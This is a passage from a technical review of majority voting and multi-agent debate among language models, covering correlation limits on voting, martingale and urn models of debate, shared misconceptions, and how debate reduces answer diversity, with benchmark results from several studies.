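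### Why this is not the limit on the vote

For samples from one model, the correlation in this formula arises because some questions in a benchmark are easier than others. The samples are independent on any given question, but across the benchmark, if one sample is correct, the question is more likely to be easy, so another sample is more likely to be correct too. If q is the probability of a correct answer on a question, then r is the variance of q across questions divided by s(1 − s).

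Bay and Yearick measured both kinds of correlation. Across questions, r was between 0.41 and 0.61 for the two Llama-3 models on GSM8K and MATH, so 1/r is about 2. Within a question, the correlation between the five sessions of Llama-3.2-1B was about 0.0007, which is practically zero. Within-question correlation can become important when agents read each other's answers or when different models share the same errors.

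The effective number of votes therefore describes how precisely the samples measure the model's average accuracy. For Llama-3-8B on 128 GSM8K problems, with s = 0.77 and r = 0.47, one sample per problem gives a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Drawing 10,000 samples per problem reduces it only to 2.6 points, because the result still depends on which 128 problems the benchmark contains. Treating all 1.28 million samples as independent would give 0.04 points, which is far too small. To measure average accuracy, Bay and Yearick recommend drawing about two samples per question and using the rest of the budget for more questions.

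The limit on the vote's accuracy depends on how many questions have a correct modal answer, which r does not measure. In the benchmark with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.4, r is 0.216, so the effective number of votes cannot exceed 4.6. Five independent votes, each with the benchmark's average accuracy of 62.5%, would produce a correct majority 72% of the time, but the actual vote peaks below 65% and then approaches 50%.

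### Saturation in "Diversity Combining"

In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the correlation ceiling to explain why voting levels off. They compare samples to copies of a radio signal that reach a receiver by different paths. The receiver gains less from combining the copies when they are more closely correlated. Their experiments used up to 32 samples from each of three open models on GSM8K, with 100 questions in each of five runs.

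| Model | Effective number of votes at 32 samples | Accuracy of the 32-sample vote | Prediction if all questions were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.67 | 81.9% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 | 79.3% | 99.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.13 | 42.4% | 20.6% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the effective number rose only from 1.42 with 4 samples to 1.67 with 32. A later test with Qwen3.5-9B, a model that reasons at length before answering, gave 2.53 at 32 samples. These figures validly measure how much the samples reveal about average accuracy, but they do not mean that the vote on a question contains only two independent opinions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues state that the samples for each question are independent and that the correlation arises across questions.

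The predictions in the last column fail because they apply the language model's average accuracy to every question. A statistical model that lets accuracy vary between questions, again using a beta distribution, came within 0.8 to 1.5 points of the actual results. Because it treats the samples on each question as fully independent, its close fit supports the view that differences between questions cause the plateau.

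An experiment with different prompts also helps separate the two limits. Yu, Zhang and colleagues gave each of eight samples a different prompt template, for example one asking for algebra and another for an estimate. Across five models and 12 benchmarks, this lowered the correlation in 55 of 60 combinations, by 16% on average. If correlation were limiting the vote, accuracy should have risen fairly consistently. Instead, average accuracy changed by no more than two points in each subject area, rising in some and falling in others. The test is imperfect because a new template can also change the accuracy of individual samples.

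Their accuracy figures also understate what a plurality vote would achieve, because a vote counts as correct only if more than half the samples are correct, with half credit for an exact tie. A plurality vote can succeed with fewer correct samples, as it often did for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues turn the formula into a rule for choosing the number of samples. They estimate r from four samples per question on a test set with known answers. They stop sampling when one more sample would raise the effective number of votes by less than 0.025. With r = 0.60, this happens at six samples. In five tests on mathematics, question answering and reading comprehension, the rule's accuracy was 96% to 103% of that of 32 votes. It used 25% to 44% of the computation, including the initial four samples.

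The rule probably works because a high correlation usually means the model gets most questions either almost always right or almost always wrong, and a few votes settle such questions. But the rule can still fail badly, as it does on the benchmark with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.4. Following it there would mean taking 23 samples, and the vote would be 58.2% accurate, compared with 62.5% for a single sample and 64.6% for a vote of three.

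### Predicting the curve from two calls

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, worked out how much one can infer about larger votes from two answers per question. The method applies to questions with two options and requires a set of them with known answers. From that set, it uses the share *a* of single answers that are correct and the share *b* of questions on which both answers are correct.

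If a model answers a question correctly with probability q, a vote of three is correct with probability 3q² − 2q³. Averaged over the benchmark, the accuracy of three votes is therefore 3b minus twice the average of q³. Two answers per question do not determine the average of q³, but they restrict it to a range. The accuracy of a three-sample vote must lie between

b + 2(a − b)²/(1 − a) and 3b − 2b²/a.

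The lower bound is greater than a whenever exactly one of the two answers is correct more than twice as often as both are wrong. A vote of three then beats a single answer on average, however difficulty varies between questions.

Liu tested this with Llama 3.1-8B on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions have the same meaning. The model answered each of 6,144 question pairs twice. Both answers were wrong for 966 pairs, exactly one was correct for 2,310, and both were correct for 2,868. Since 2,310 is more than twice 966, voting should help. A single answer was correct 65.5% of the time, and the bounds on accuracy with three votes are 67.2% and 73.5%. After allowing for sampling error, the guaranteed gain was 0.70 points. When the model answered 1,024 of the pairs a third time, the actual gain was 3.22 points.

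The method can also show that voting is not worthwhile. On QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, Qwen2.5-7B was correct about 84% of the time at a low temperature of 0.2. Its two answers differed in correctness on only 0.6% of examples. Liu calculated that, because the model repeated its mistakes, three or five votes could not raise accuracy by even half a percentage point.

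Two answers per question are much less useful for predicting the accuracy of large votes. Suppose a model answers half the questions on one benchmark correctly with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. On a second benchmark, it never answers a fifth of the questions correctly and answers the rest correctly with probability 0.75. Both benchmarks have an average accuracy of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.375, so the effective number of votes is also the same. But as the number of votes grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 50% on the first benchmark and 80% on the second. For this average accuracy and correlation, Liu's bounds put the accuracy of a three-sample vote between 56% and 68%, but that of a vote over unlimited samples between 30% and 90%.

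Forecasting a single value rather than a range requires an assumption about how difficulty varies between questions. Liu fitted a standard model of question difficulty to the two figures for each of 18 combinations of language model (Llama 3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini or Qwen2.5-7B), task (QQP or QNLI) and temperature. The resulting forecasts for three and five votes were wrong by about 0.2 points on average. In a further test on GSM8K with nine answers per question, voting helped, but the bounds from two answers were too wide to show this.

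The gain from voting also depends on how random the individual answers are. Raising the temperature of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.2 to 2.0 on QQP changed the effect of five votes from a loss of 0.06 points to a gain of 2.57, but made single answers less accurate. In a test on QNLI, Liu ran Phi-4-mini at temperature 2.0 and varied the wording of the question. Three votes raised its accuracy from 76.50% to 81.15%, which was still below the 84.28% accuracy of a single answer to a fixed, direct version of the question on the same examples.

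## What a round of debate does to the answers

A vote counts the agents' answers without changing them, so adding votes only makes the most common answer more likely to win. A round of debate changes the answers before the count. It can correct a wrong majority or overturn a right one, depending on which agents switch answers and why.

### The debate algorithm

As in the arithmetic example, the agents in a debate first answer alone. In each round, a program sends every agent the question, that agent's own latest response and the latest responses of the other agents it reads. All agents then answer again at the same time. After the last round, the program returns the most frequent answer.

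Agents in a debate are usually told to use the other responses as advice. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter instruction. Each agent had to check its previous answer against the others and write a short note on the most important agreement or disagreement before answering again. If the final vote was tied, a judge model picked the winner.

Debates also differ in who reads whom. Choi and colleagues tested three patterns:

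- In a decentralized debate, every agent reads every other agent. Five agents, each also rereading its own response, make 25 readings per round.
- In a sparse debate, each agent reads only a few neighbours. If five agents form a ring and each reads the two beside it, a round takes 15 readings, but an answer needs two rounds to reach everyone.
- In a centralized debate, one agent reads all the responses and writes the updated response for the round, so the result depends heavily on that agent.

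Agents can also speak one after another, or a separate agent can summarize each round for the rest. Choi and colleagues did not test these versions.

### Three idealized ways of revising

The outcome of debate depends on why agents switch answers, as a short calculation shows. Suppose five agents answer a two-option question independently, each correct with probability 0.6. A majority vote over these answers is correct with probability 0.683. The agents then revise their answers until they all agree, following one of three rules.

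Under random copying, each agent adopts the answer of an agent picked at random, possibly itself. If k of the five agents are correct, each is correct in the next round with probability k/5, so the expected number of correct agents is still k. The actual number stops changing once it reaches 0 or 5. Since the expected number stays at k throughout, the team ends with all five correct with probability k/5.

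Under majority following, every agent adopts the majority answer, and the team agrees after one round.

Under biased persuasion, one agent at a time changes its answer, and each change is r times as likely to go from wrong to correct as the other way. The number of correct agents then moves up and down like the fortune of a gambler with favourable odds. By the standard formula for such a gambler, the team ends up correct with probability

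(1 − r⁻ᵏ) / (1 − r⁻⁵).

The table gives the probability that the team ends up correct, for each number of correct first answers.

| Correct first answers | Probability of this number | Random copying | Majority following | Biased persuasion, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.516 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.774 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.903 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.968 |
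| 5 | 0.078 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All cases | 1 | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.859 |

Random copying gradually removes the vote's advantage over the average agent. The average agent's accuracy stays at 0.6, while the vote's accuracy falls from 0.683 before the debate to 0.635 after one round and 0.617 after two, and approaches 0.6 with further rounds. Majority following raises the average agent's accuracy to 0.683 and leaves the vote's accuracy unchanged.

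Biased persuasion can be more accurate than the vote, even without a large bias. The team is correct with probability 0.685 when r = 1.2, about the same as the vote, and 0.774 when r = 1.5. The bias also helps on questions that most agents get wrong. If each agent is correct with probability 0.4, the team is correct with probability 0.4 under random copying, 0.317 under majority following, and 0.589 under biased persuasion with r = 1.5.

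### A model in which debate is neutral

Choi and colleagues proposed a model of debate in which, as in random copying, agents' accuracy stays the same on average. An agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer, which work like the numbers of balls of different colours in an urn. An agent with three balls for the correct answer and two for a wrong one answers correctly with probability 3/5. In general, an agent with α balls for the correct answer out of a total of S is correct with probability p = α/S. Formally, the agent draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over such sets, and then draws its answer from those probabilities.

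In each round, the agent adds one ball for every answer it reads, including its own, in the colour of that answer. Suppose five agents each start with three balls for the correct answer and two for the wrong one. If four of them answer correctly, every agent then holds seven balls for the correct answer and three for the wrong one, and its belief in the correct answer rises from 0.6 to 0.7. If only two answer correctly, that belief falls to 0.5.

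The proof takes one line of algebra. Suppose an agent reads n answers, and the agents that gave them are correct with average probability m. The expected number of correct answers among them is n × m, so the reader's expected new belief is

(S × p + n × m) / (S + n).

If m equals p, this is p. Such a sequence is called a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything so far, is its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example. Individual debates may raise or lower the belief, but the average over many debates stays the same.

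This theorem is about an individual agent's belief, but Choi and colleagues conclude from it more broadly that voting accounts for essentially all of the improvement. That conclusion is consistent with the model, but constant belief alone does not establish it. In the urn example, the vote is correct with probability 0.683 before the debate and 0.667 after one round, although the average agent's accuracy stays at 0.6. When agents follow the majority, the average agent improves, so the martingale property no longer holds, but debate still does not beat the vote.

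### What the proof assumes

The most important assumption is that agents count answers without judging them. A correct answer with a sound derivation therefore counts as much as a wrong answer with a blunder in its derivation. If agents can distinguish the two even slightly, their expected belief in the correct answer rises.

The proof also requires that the agents being read are, on average, exactly as likely to be correct as the reader. This holds for identical agents that all read one another, because they all add the same balls and so keep identical beliefs. It also holds for an agent that only rereads its own answers, and for separate groups of identical agents.

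In a sparse debate, an individual agent's expected belief can change from one round to the next. In Choi and colleagues' example, four identical agents form a ring, each starts with one ball for the correct answer and one for a wrong one, and only the first agent answers correctly. After reading these answers, the first agent and its two neighbours have a belief of 2/5 in the correct answer, and the agent opposite the first has 1/5. The opposite agent's belief should rise in the next round, because the three answers it reads, including its own, come from beliefs averaging 1/3. The two neighbours should each lose half as much as it gains, so the team's average belief stays constant in expectation.

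Choi and colleagues show that when agents have different beliefs, the team's combined belief is a martingale, meaning that a round of debate doesn't change it on average, if all agents read one another and start with the same number of balls. Different beliefs alone therefore don't give debate an advantage. Debate needs some process that favours the correct answer.

### Debate against the vote on seven benchmarks

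Choi and colleagues tested five copies each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on seven benchmarks. Three appear for the first time in this report: the formal logic section of MMLU; HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text; and HH-RLHF, where it picks the more helpful and less harmful of two replies. The table compares a single copy, a vote over the five first answers, and a vote after two rounds of decentralized debate.

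| Benchmark (questions) | Qwen: single | Qwen: vote | Qwen: debate | Llama: single | Llama: vote | Llama: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (100) | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% | 73.2% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K (300) | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% | 73.9% | 87.3% | 79.3% |
| Professional medicine (272) | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 74.4% | 82.0% | 78.7% |
| Formal logic (126) | 49.1% | 54.0% | 55.6% | 37.9% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
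| HellaSwag (300) | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 62.7% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| CommonsenseQA (300) | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 67.7% | 78.0% | 72.7% |
| HH-RLHF (300) | 47.7% | 48.7% | 49.7% | 44.4% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Average | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% |

The vote leads debate by 3.1 points on average for both models. For Qwen, the whole lead comes from the arithmetic expressions, where debate scored below a single copy. Without them, the vote averages 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still leads without them, 69.7% to 67.2%. Excluding GSM8K as well leaves only multiple-choice questions, on which debate leads by 1.3 points for Qwen and the vote leads by 1.4 for Llama.

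Most gaps on individual benchmarks are too small to distinguish from chance. An accuracy of 80% on 300 questions has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Qwen's 23-point loss on arithmetic is far too large to be chance, but its 2.7-point gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance.

Longer debates did worse on average under most patterns, and the centralized pattern did worst. With Llama, centralized debates scored below a single copy of the model.

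| Average over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote over five copies | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Decentralized debate, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 73.8 / 71.1 / 70.5% | 69.3 / 67.9 / 67.6% |
| Sparse debate, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 73.3 / 72.2 / 71.6% | 69.9 / 67.9 / 67.5% |
| Centralized debate, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 65.5 / 66.1 / 66.7% | 60.9 / 60.5 / 56.7% |

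With five agents in each case, even the two-round debates used three times as many answers as the vote.

### Larger models and assigned roles

With Qwen2.5-32B, majority voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and 86.7% on HellaSwag, and two-round decentralized debate scored nearly the same, at 94.0% and 86.3%. A single copy of the model scored 75.7% on GSM8K, well below the 7B model's 87.1%. This suggests that some of its answers were cut off or unreadable, so the comparison may be weak evidence of how the larger model reasons.

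Results were similar with three GPT-4 agents. After one round, debate scored 98.7% on arithmetic, compared with 99.7% for voting, and 87.9% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 87.2% for voting. Both methods scored 90.8% on HellaSwag. After three rounds, debate was ahead of voting on CommonsenseQA and behind on the other three benchmarks.

Choi and colleagues also prompted five copies of Qwen2.5-7B to take different roles. On GSM8K, a team that included a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist scored 93.7% by voting and 80.3% after two rounds of decentralized debate. On the medical questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 82.4% by voting and 84.2% after debate, a gain of five questions out of 272.

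### Steering the debate towards correct answers

If neutral updating holds debate back, biasing agents towards correct answers should improve it. Choi and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. They used the answer key to identify correct responses, and once an agent gave the correct answer, it kept that answer for the rest of the debate. After five rounds of decentralized debate, average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for the plain vote.

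No real system could use this method, because it requires knowing the correct answers. Even so, it scored only 94.0% on arithmetic, below the 99.0% for majority voting. Agents that keep their correct answers can still be outvoted if the others settle on one wrong answer.

Two practical variants used the majority answer in place of the answer key. In one, agents that agreed with the previous round's majority kept their answers. In the other, each agent adopted the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise sampled a new response. After two rounds of decentralized debate, both averaged 76.3%, about three points above ordinary debate but slightly below the vote. This is expected from the derivation for majority following, because copying the majority can preserve the vote's accuracy but adds no information about which majorities are wrong.

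### Where the flat curves begin

Choi and colleagues tested the martingale on real models by plotting the average accuracy of the five agents over five rounds, and described the curves as essentially flat. The table compares the first and last points of Qwen's curves with the accuracy of the model's independent answers.

| Benchmark | Independent answers | Curve at round 1 | Curve at round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
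| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 54.0% | 49.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 49.4% | 40.5% |
| HellaSwag | 78.8% | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7% | 46.1% | 45.6% |

The curves almost certainly begin after the first exchange. If round 1 meant the first independent answers, the first two columns of figures should nearly match, but the arithmetic figure drops from 81.4% to 54.0%, which is too much for sampling error. Llama's arithmetic figure also drops, from 73.2% for independent answers to 63.4% at round 1.

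The first exchange therefore reduced accuracy on arithmetic considerably, and the flat curves leave out this loss. Some of it may come from the format of the responses. After two rounds, the average Qwen agent was correct on 48.8% of the arithmetic questions, yet a vote among the five scored 76.0%. The answers marked wrong must have differed from one another or been unreadable, because the vote would have been wrong more often if the agents had agreed on a wrong number. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the first exchange changed Qwen's average accuracy by less than two points.

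Flatness in later rounds is also weak evidence for the urn model. Majority following would also produce a jump in the first round and a flat line afterwards, because agents that already agree would keep their answers. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that one round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and that by round 3 every wrong decision was unanimous. The formal logic results do not look flat, since Qwen lost nine points between rounds 1 and 5.

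Choi and colleagues ran a second, more direct test on sparse debates about formal logic. They ran each next round five times from the same starting point and compared the average accuracy before and after. Across three rounds with each of two models, accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +2.3 points, rising in five of the six cases. These results fit an approximate martingale on one benchmark, but they do not explain the large losses on arithmetic.

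### Shared misconceptions

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, start from a different account of what an answer does to its reader. They assume that a model first infers a hidden concept behind the question and then writes a response that fits it. For a multiplication, the concept might be the procedure for multiplying. The responses a model reads help it infer the concept. The weight of each concept θ is proportional to

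P(question | θ) × P(θ) × P(response 1 | θ) × … × P(response n | θ).

A model answering alone would use only the first two factors, and each response it reads multiplies their product by another factor. Suppose a model gives the true concept a weight of 0.6 and a misconception 0.4, and each response is twice as likely under the concept it supports as under the other. After the model reads three responses that support the misconception and two that support the truth, the odds of the misconception double, and its probability rises from 40% to 57%. With 30 responses against 20, the probability exceeds 99.8%. In the urn model, if 40% of the responses are correct, they can never push the reader's belief in the correct answer below 40%. Estornell and Liu's agents move towards certainty because they treat repeated answers as separate evidence.

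They prove three results from this formula. As the number of identical agents grows, the concept to which they assign the highest probability almost surely stays the same from one round to the next. As the number of similar responses grows, the next answer comes to depend only on the concept those responses share, and not on the question. The expected accuracy of the debate falls as more agents share the same misconception. A model has a misconception if it rates a wrong concept as a better explanation than the true one for more than half of the relevant questions.

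The first two results are limits, so they don't show how many agents are needed for the effect to matter. The framework also assumes that a model's response depends on the question and the other responses only through the concept it infers. A minority can still win within this framework. If each correct response multiplied the odds in its favor by four and each wrong one by two, two correct responses would outweigh three wrong ones, by 16 to 8. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that debate can strengthen correct ideas when responses are diverse and entrench errors when responses are correlated.

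Estornell and Liu tested teams of six agents over ten rounds of debate, using GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Teams whose agents all used the same model beat a single agent using that model in 15 of 16 comparisons. The largest gain was on arithmetic with GPT-3.5, from 53% to 88%. Estornell and Liu did not compare debate with a vote over the agents' first answers, and such a vote could account for much of these gains.

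They also changed what agents read between rounds. A program dropped responses that were too similar to one another or not relevant enough to the question, and a model listed and corrected errors in the rest. With GPT-3.5, the combined method raised debate's accuracy from 74% to 79% on MMLU and from 63% to 69% on TruthfulQA. Some of these changes lowered accuracy when used alone.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) studies a related effect using physics models of how particles align with their neighbours. It predicts that the agents will abruptly converge on a shared bias once conformity passes a threshold, which depends on their initial bias and the randomness of their answers.

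### Work that extends or disputes the martingale result

Several newer models of debate keep the urn and add evidence that favours the correct answer. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), each agent also privately critiques the responses, and the critique adds balls to that agent's urn. Suppose that after an ordinary round an agent holds ten balls, six of them for the correct answer, and its critique adds the equivalent of two more, split 80 to 20 in favour of the correct answer. Its belief in the correct answer rises from 0.6 to 7.6/12 ≈ 0.633. Belief rises whenever the critique favours the correct answer more strongly than the agent already did. The paper trains language models to produce such critiques. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* makes belief in the correct answer drift upward by giving more weight to confident answers, which works if confident answers are more likely to be correct.

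These results follow from the arithmetic of weighted averages, so they don't show whether real agents recognize good reasoning. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. For each model and each of two benchmarks, they took 50 debates whose first answers included both a correct and a wrong one. They removed the answers from the written reasoning and gave an agent either correct reasoning or wrong reasoning of the same length. The odds that the agent assigned to the correct answer were about 7 to 245 times as high after correct reasoning, depending on the model and benchmark. Correct reasoning also helped more than wrong reasoning hurt, as biased persuasion requires.

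Whether this is enough to beat a vote depends on how often debate overturns correct majorities. Zhao and colleagues write the change in accuracy relative to a vote over the first answers as

H × R + Z × I − V × L.

H is the share of questions where some agent is correct but the vote is wrong, and R is the fraction of those that debate corrects. Z is the share where no agent is correct, and I is the fraction of those where debate still finds the answer. V is the share where the vote is correct, and L is the fraction of those that debate makes wrong. For five agents that are each correct with probability 0.6, H is 0.307, Z is 0.010 and V is 0.683. To match the vote's accuracy, debate must then correct a little over 2% of the questions in H for every 1% of the questions in V that it makes wrong.

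In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the balance depended on the model. Debate among four copies of Qwen2.5-3B improved little on the vote, as expected of a martingale, while Qwen3-4B gained from debate. In a broader test on five benchmarks, which included teams of slightly altered copies of a model, the first answers were 76.1% accurate. Adding the judge for tied votes raised accuracy to 76.5%, and three rounds of debate raised it to 78.5%, so the judge explains only a small part of the gain. OLMo-3-7B, however, lost accuracy through debate on MATH-500, even though the vote had missed an available correct answer on 3 to 6% of the questions.

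In *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that debate is unnecessary. On difficult questions from six benchmarks, five agents averaged 14.0% by voting and 22.1% after decentralized debate. But they chose questions that a single agent consistently got wrong, and on such questions even random copying is more accurate than a vote. In the derivation above, when each agent is correct with probability 0.4, random copying is correct with probability 0.4 and the vote with probability 0.317. They also left out easier questions, on which debate could overturn correct majorities. Still, debate's accuracy rose as the team grew from one agent to five, which random copying does not readily explain.

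*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the martingale result with a theorem from *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (2025). That theorem uses hidden concepts like Estornell and Liu's and gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote. The two results do not contradict each other, because they assume different ways of updating.

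Another argument against debate comes from information theory. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites work by Shin, who argues that agents with no outside input can only lose information about the truth as they pass answers along. This holds if each round's answers depend only on the answers before them. In the usual algorithm, though, agents also reread the question each round and can work it out again. Even if the total information fell, the final vote could still improve, because a vote over the first answers ignores the reasoning that came with them.

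Debate may also help only on some kinds of question. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on subjects ranging from academic reasoning to moral trade-offs. Debate beat the vote by 15 points on reasoning within academic disciplines, and made no difference or lowered accuracy elsewhere. Those questions were also among the ones where wrong majorities most often became entrenched.

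## How debate reduces the number of independent opinions

Agents that read one another's answers tend to converge on the same one, so a vote after a debate may rest on fewer independent opinions than there are voters. The size of this loss affects how much a debate can gain from extra agents and how strongly their agreement suggests that the answer is correct.

### A law for effective team size

Bertalanič and Fortuna propose a formula for the loss. They name it after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling measurements of 1913 showed each person contributing less as the group grew. The formula starts from the effective number of votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), and lets the correlation r shrink as the team grows, in proportion to N^(−b). The effective share of a team of N agents is then

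R(N) = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−b)),

and its effective size is N × R(N). The constant c sets the level of correlation, and b sets how fast correlation falls as agents join. The value of b separates three regimes:

- If b = 0, there is a hard ceiling, and the effective size approaches 1/c. With c = 0.5, no team is worth more than two agents.
- If b lies between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but ever more slowly, roughly as N^b/c. With b = 0.25, doubling it takes 16 times as many agents.
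- If b is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to N.

Bertalanič and Fortuna estimate c and b mainly from the variety of the agents' answers. For each question they calculate the entropy H = −Σ pₐ log₂ pₐ, where pₐ is the share of agents giving answer a, and take 2^H as the effective number of answers. This number, like Bay and Yearick's version, 1/Σpₐ², equals the number of different answers when all are equally common. The five first answers in the arithmetic example (246 twice, and 486, 236 and 327 once each) count as 3.8 effective answers.

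### Up to 30 agents on three benchmarks

The main experiments used teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Hard (724 difficult MMLU questions). The agents answered alone and then revised twice, under one of three conditions. In debate, each agent read all the other agents' answers and shortened versions of their reasoning. In the reflection control, each agent read only its own earlier response. In the placebo condition, each agent read responses to unrelated questions, formatted as if teammates had written them.

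| Benchmark | Condition | Effective answers, 30 agents | All agree, correct | All agree, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Debate | 1.79 | 21% | 26% |
| GSM-Hard | Reflection | 6.10 | 9% | 3% |
| GSM-Hard | Placebo | 6.44 | 9% | 2% |
| MMLU-Hard | Debate | 1.12 | 50% | 30% |
| MMLU-Hard | Reflection | 1.21 | 45% | 24% |
| MMLU-Hard | Placebo | 1.37 | 34% | 14% |
| GPQA Diamond | Debate | 1.15 | 28% | 48% |
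| GPQA Diamond | Reflection | 1.29 | 22% | 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | Placebo | 1.76 | 13% | 11% |

On GSM-Hard, the number of effective answers levelled off near 1.8 with debate, but reached about 6 and was still growing in the two conditions without peer influence. The fitted b was close to 0 for debate and about 0.25 for the other two. The gap was larger for Llama 3.1 8B, with 1.9 effective answers after debate and 10.8 after reflection. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 1.2 and 3.8.

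The lost variety made little difference to the vote. With 30 agents, debate and reflection were within two percentage points of each other on all three benchmarks. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the gain usually credited to debate comes from answering again, not from what the other agents wrote. The placebo supports this on GSM-Hard, where it produced nearly the same variety as reflection. But the placebo is not a pure control, because worked solutions to other problems may help an agent with its arithmetic.

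When fitted to Qwen2.5-7B teams of two, three and five agents, the formula also predicted the effective number of answers for teams of seven to 30, with an average error of 5.5%. For debate on GSM-Hard, it predicted that 30 agents would give 1.72 effective answers.

### Peers multiplied by rounds

Bertalanič and Fortuna also derive how fast debate removes disagreement. Suppose that most agents already share one answer, and that a dissenting agent adopts it with probability *a* for each peer it reads. After reading k such peers, the agent still dissents with probability (1 − a)^k. After t rounds, the remaining disagreement is about

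d₀ × (1 − a)^(k × t),

where d₀ is the disagreement at the start. The number of peers and the number of rounds therefore matter only through their product. If *a* is 0.05, reading two peers for six rounds and reading four peers for three rounds both leave 54% of the initial disagreement.

They tested this prediction with Qwen2.5-7B by comparing debates that had the same product. In ten-agent teams on GSM-Hard, agreement was 0.48 to 0.54 when the product was 2 and 0.66 to 0.69 when it was 12. The prediction held less well for single-round debates. On MMLU-Hard, agreement was about 0.97 when agents read four peers in one round, but 0.86 to 0.89 when they spread the same number of readings over several rounds.

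No agent in these matched comparisons read more than four peers, and the results from full debates do not fit the product rule. On GSM-Hard, agents that began with a minority answer switched to the most common first answer 25% of the time with four peers, 34% with nine and 41% with 29. If every peer had the same independent effect, a rate of 25% with four peers would imply 88% with 29. The derivation also assumes that agents holding the most common answer keep it, but on GSM-Hard between 37% and 46% of them had switched away from it by the end of the debate. The product rule is therefore a reasonable approximation for small numbers of peers, but it overstates the effect of each additional peer in a large team.

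### What the measure counts

Agreement lowers the effective number of answers even when the shared answer is correct. The count falls to 1 if debate corrects every mistake, just as it does if every agent adopts the same error. It therefore tends to fall as accuracy rises, even if agents ignore each other. For example, if a model answers a question correctly 97% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a large number of independent samples counts as only 1.14 effective answers.

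The claim that stronger models conform more has to account for how similar their answers are without debate. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode was 87.2% accurate alone on MMLU-Hard, and its five-agent debates ended with 1.02 effective answers. That number would have been nearly as low without debate, since the same model had only 1.11 under reflection.

The count also cannot exceed the number of options, so on a four-choice question it is at most 4, however many agents vote. A low count does not mean that a vote is weak, because the count measures how varied the answers are, not how many independent votes support them. When each agent is correct with probability 0.6 on a two-option question, the count stays below 2, yet a majority vote among 101 independent agents is 97.9% accurate.

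Bertalanič and Fortuna state that independent samples have zero correlation, so that N of them count as N. But when they fitted their formula to the agents' first answers, which each agent gave before reading any other's, they found ceilings of 1/0.93 = 1.08 effective answers on MMLU-Hard and 1/0.86 = 1.16 on GPQA Diamond. One of their main findings is that 30 debating agents produce no more variety than one on MMLU-Hard, but the same is true of 30 agents that never communicate. Debate clearly reduced variety only on GSM-Hard, from about 4.7 effective answers (according to the curve for first answers) to 1.8.

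The same study also measured the correlation between agents' correctness, which partly reflects how difficult the questions are. On MMLU-Hard, this correlation was 0.957 before the debate and 0.916 after it. Bertalanič and Fortuna tried to remove the effect of difficulty by subtracting the correlation that each question's first-round accuracy would produce. After this correction, the correlation on MMLU-Hard was 0.74 for debate, 0.33 for reflection and 0.04 for the placebo. But this correction also counts any later improvement in accuracy as correlation. If independent agents went from 50% to 90% accuracy on a question, the formula would give (0.81 − 0.25)/0.25 = 2.24, which is impossible for a correlation. This probably explains why the method produced values above 1 on GSM-Hard, where accuracy rose sharply.

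These objections do not apply to the direct comparison between debate and reflection, because the two conditions used the same questions and ended with nearly the same accuracy. On GSM-Hard, all 30 agents agreed on a wrong answer for 26% of problems after debate and 3% after reflection. Debate also made unanimous correct answers more common, but by less. When all 30 agents agreed, they were right about 45% of the time after debate and 75% of the time after reflection. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, unanimous answers were about equally reliable in both conditions.

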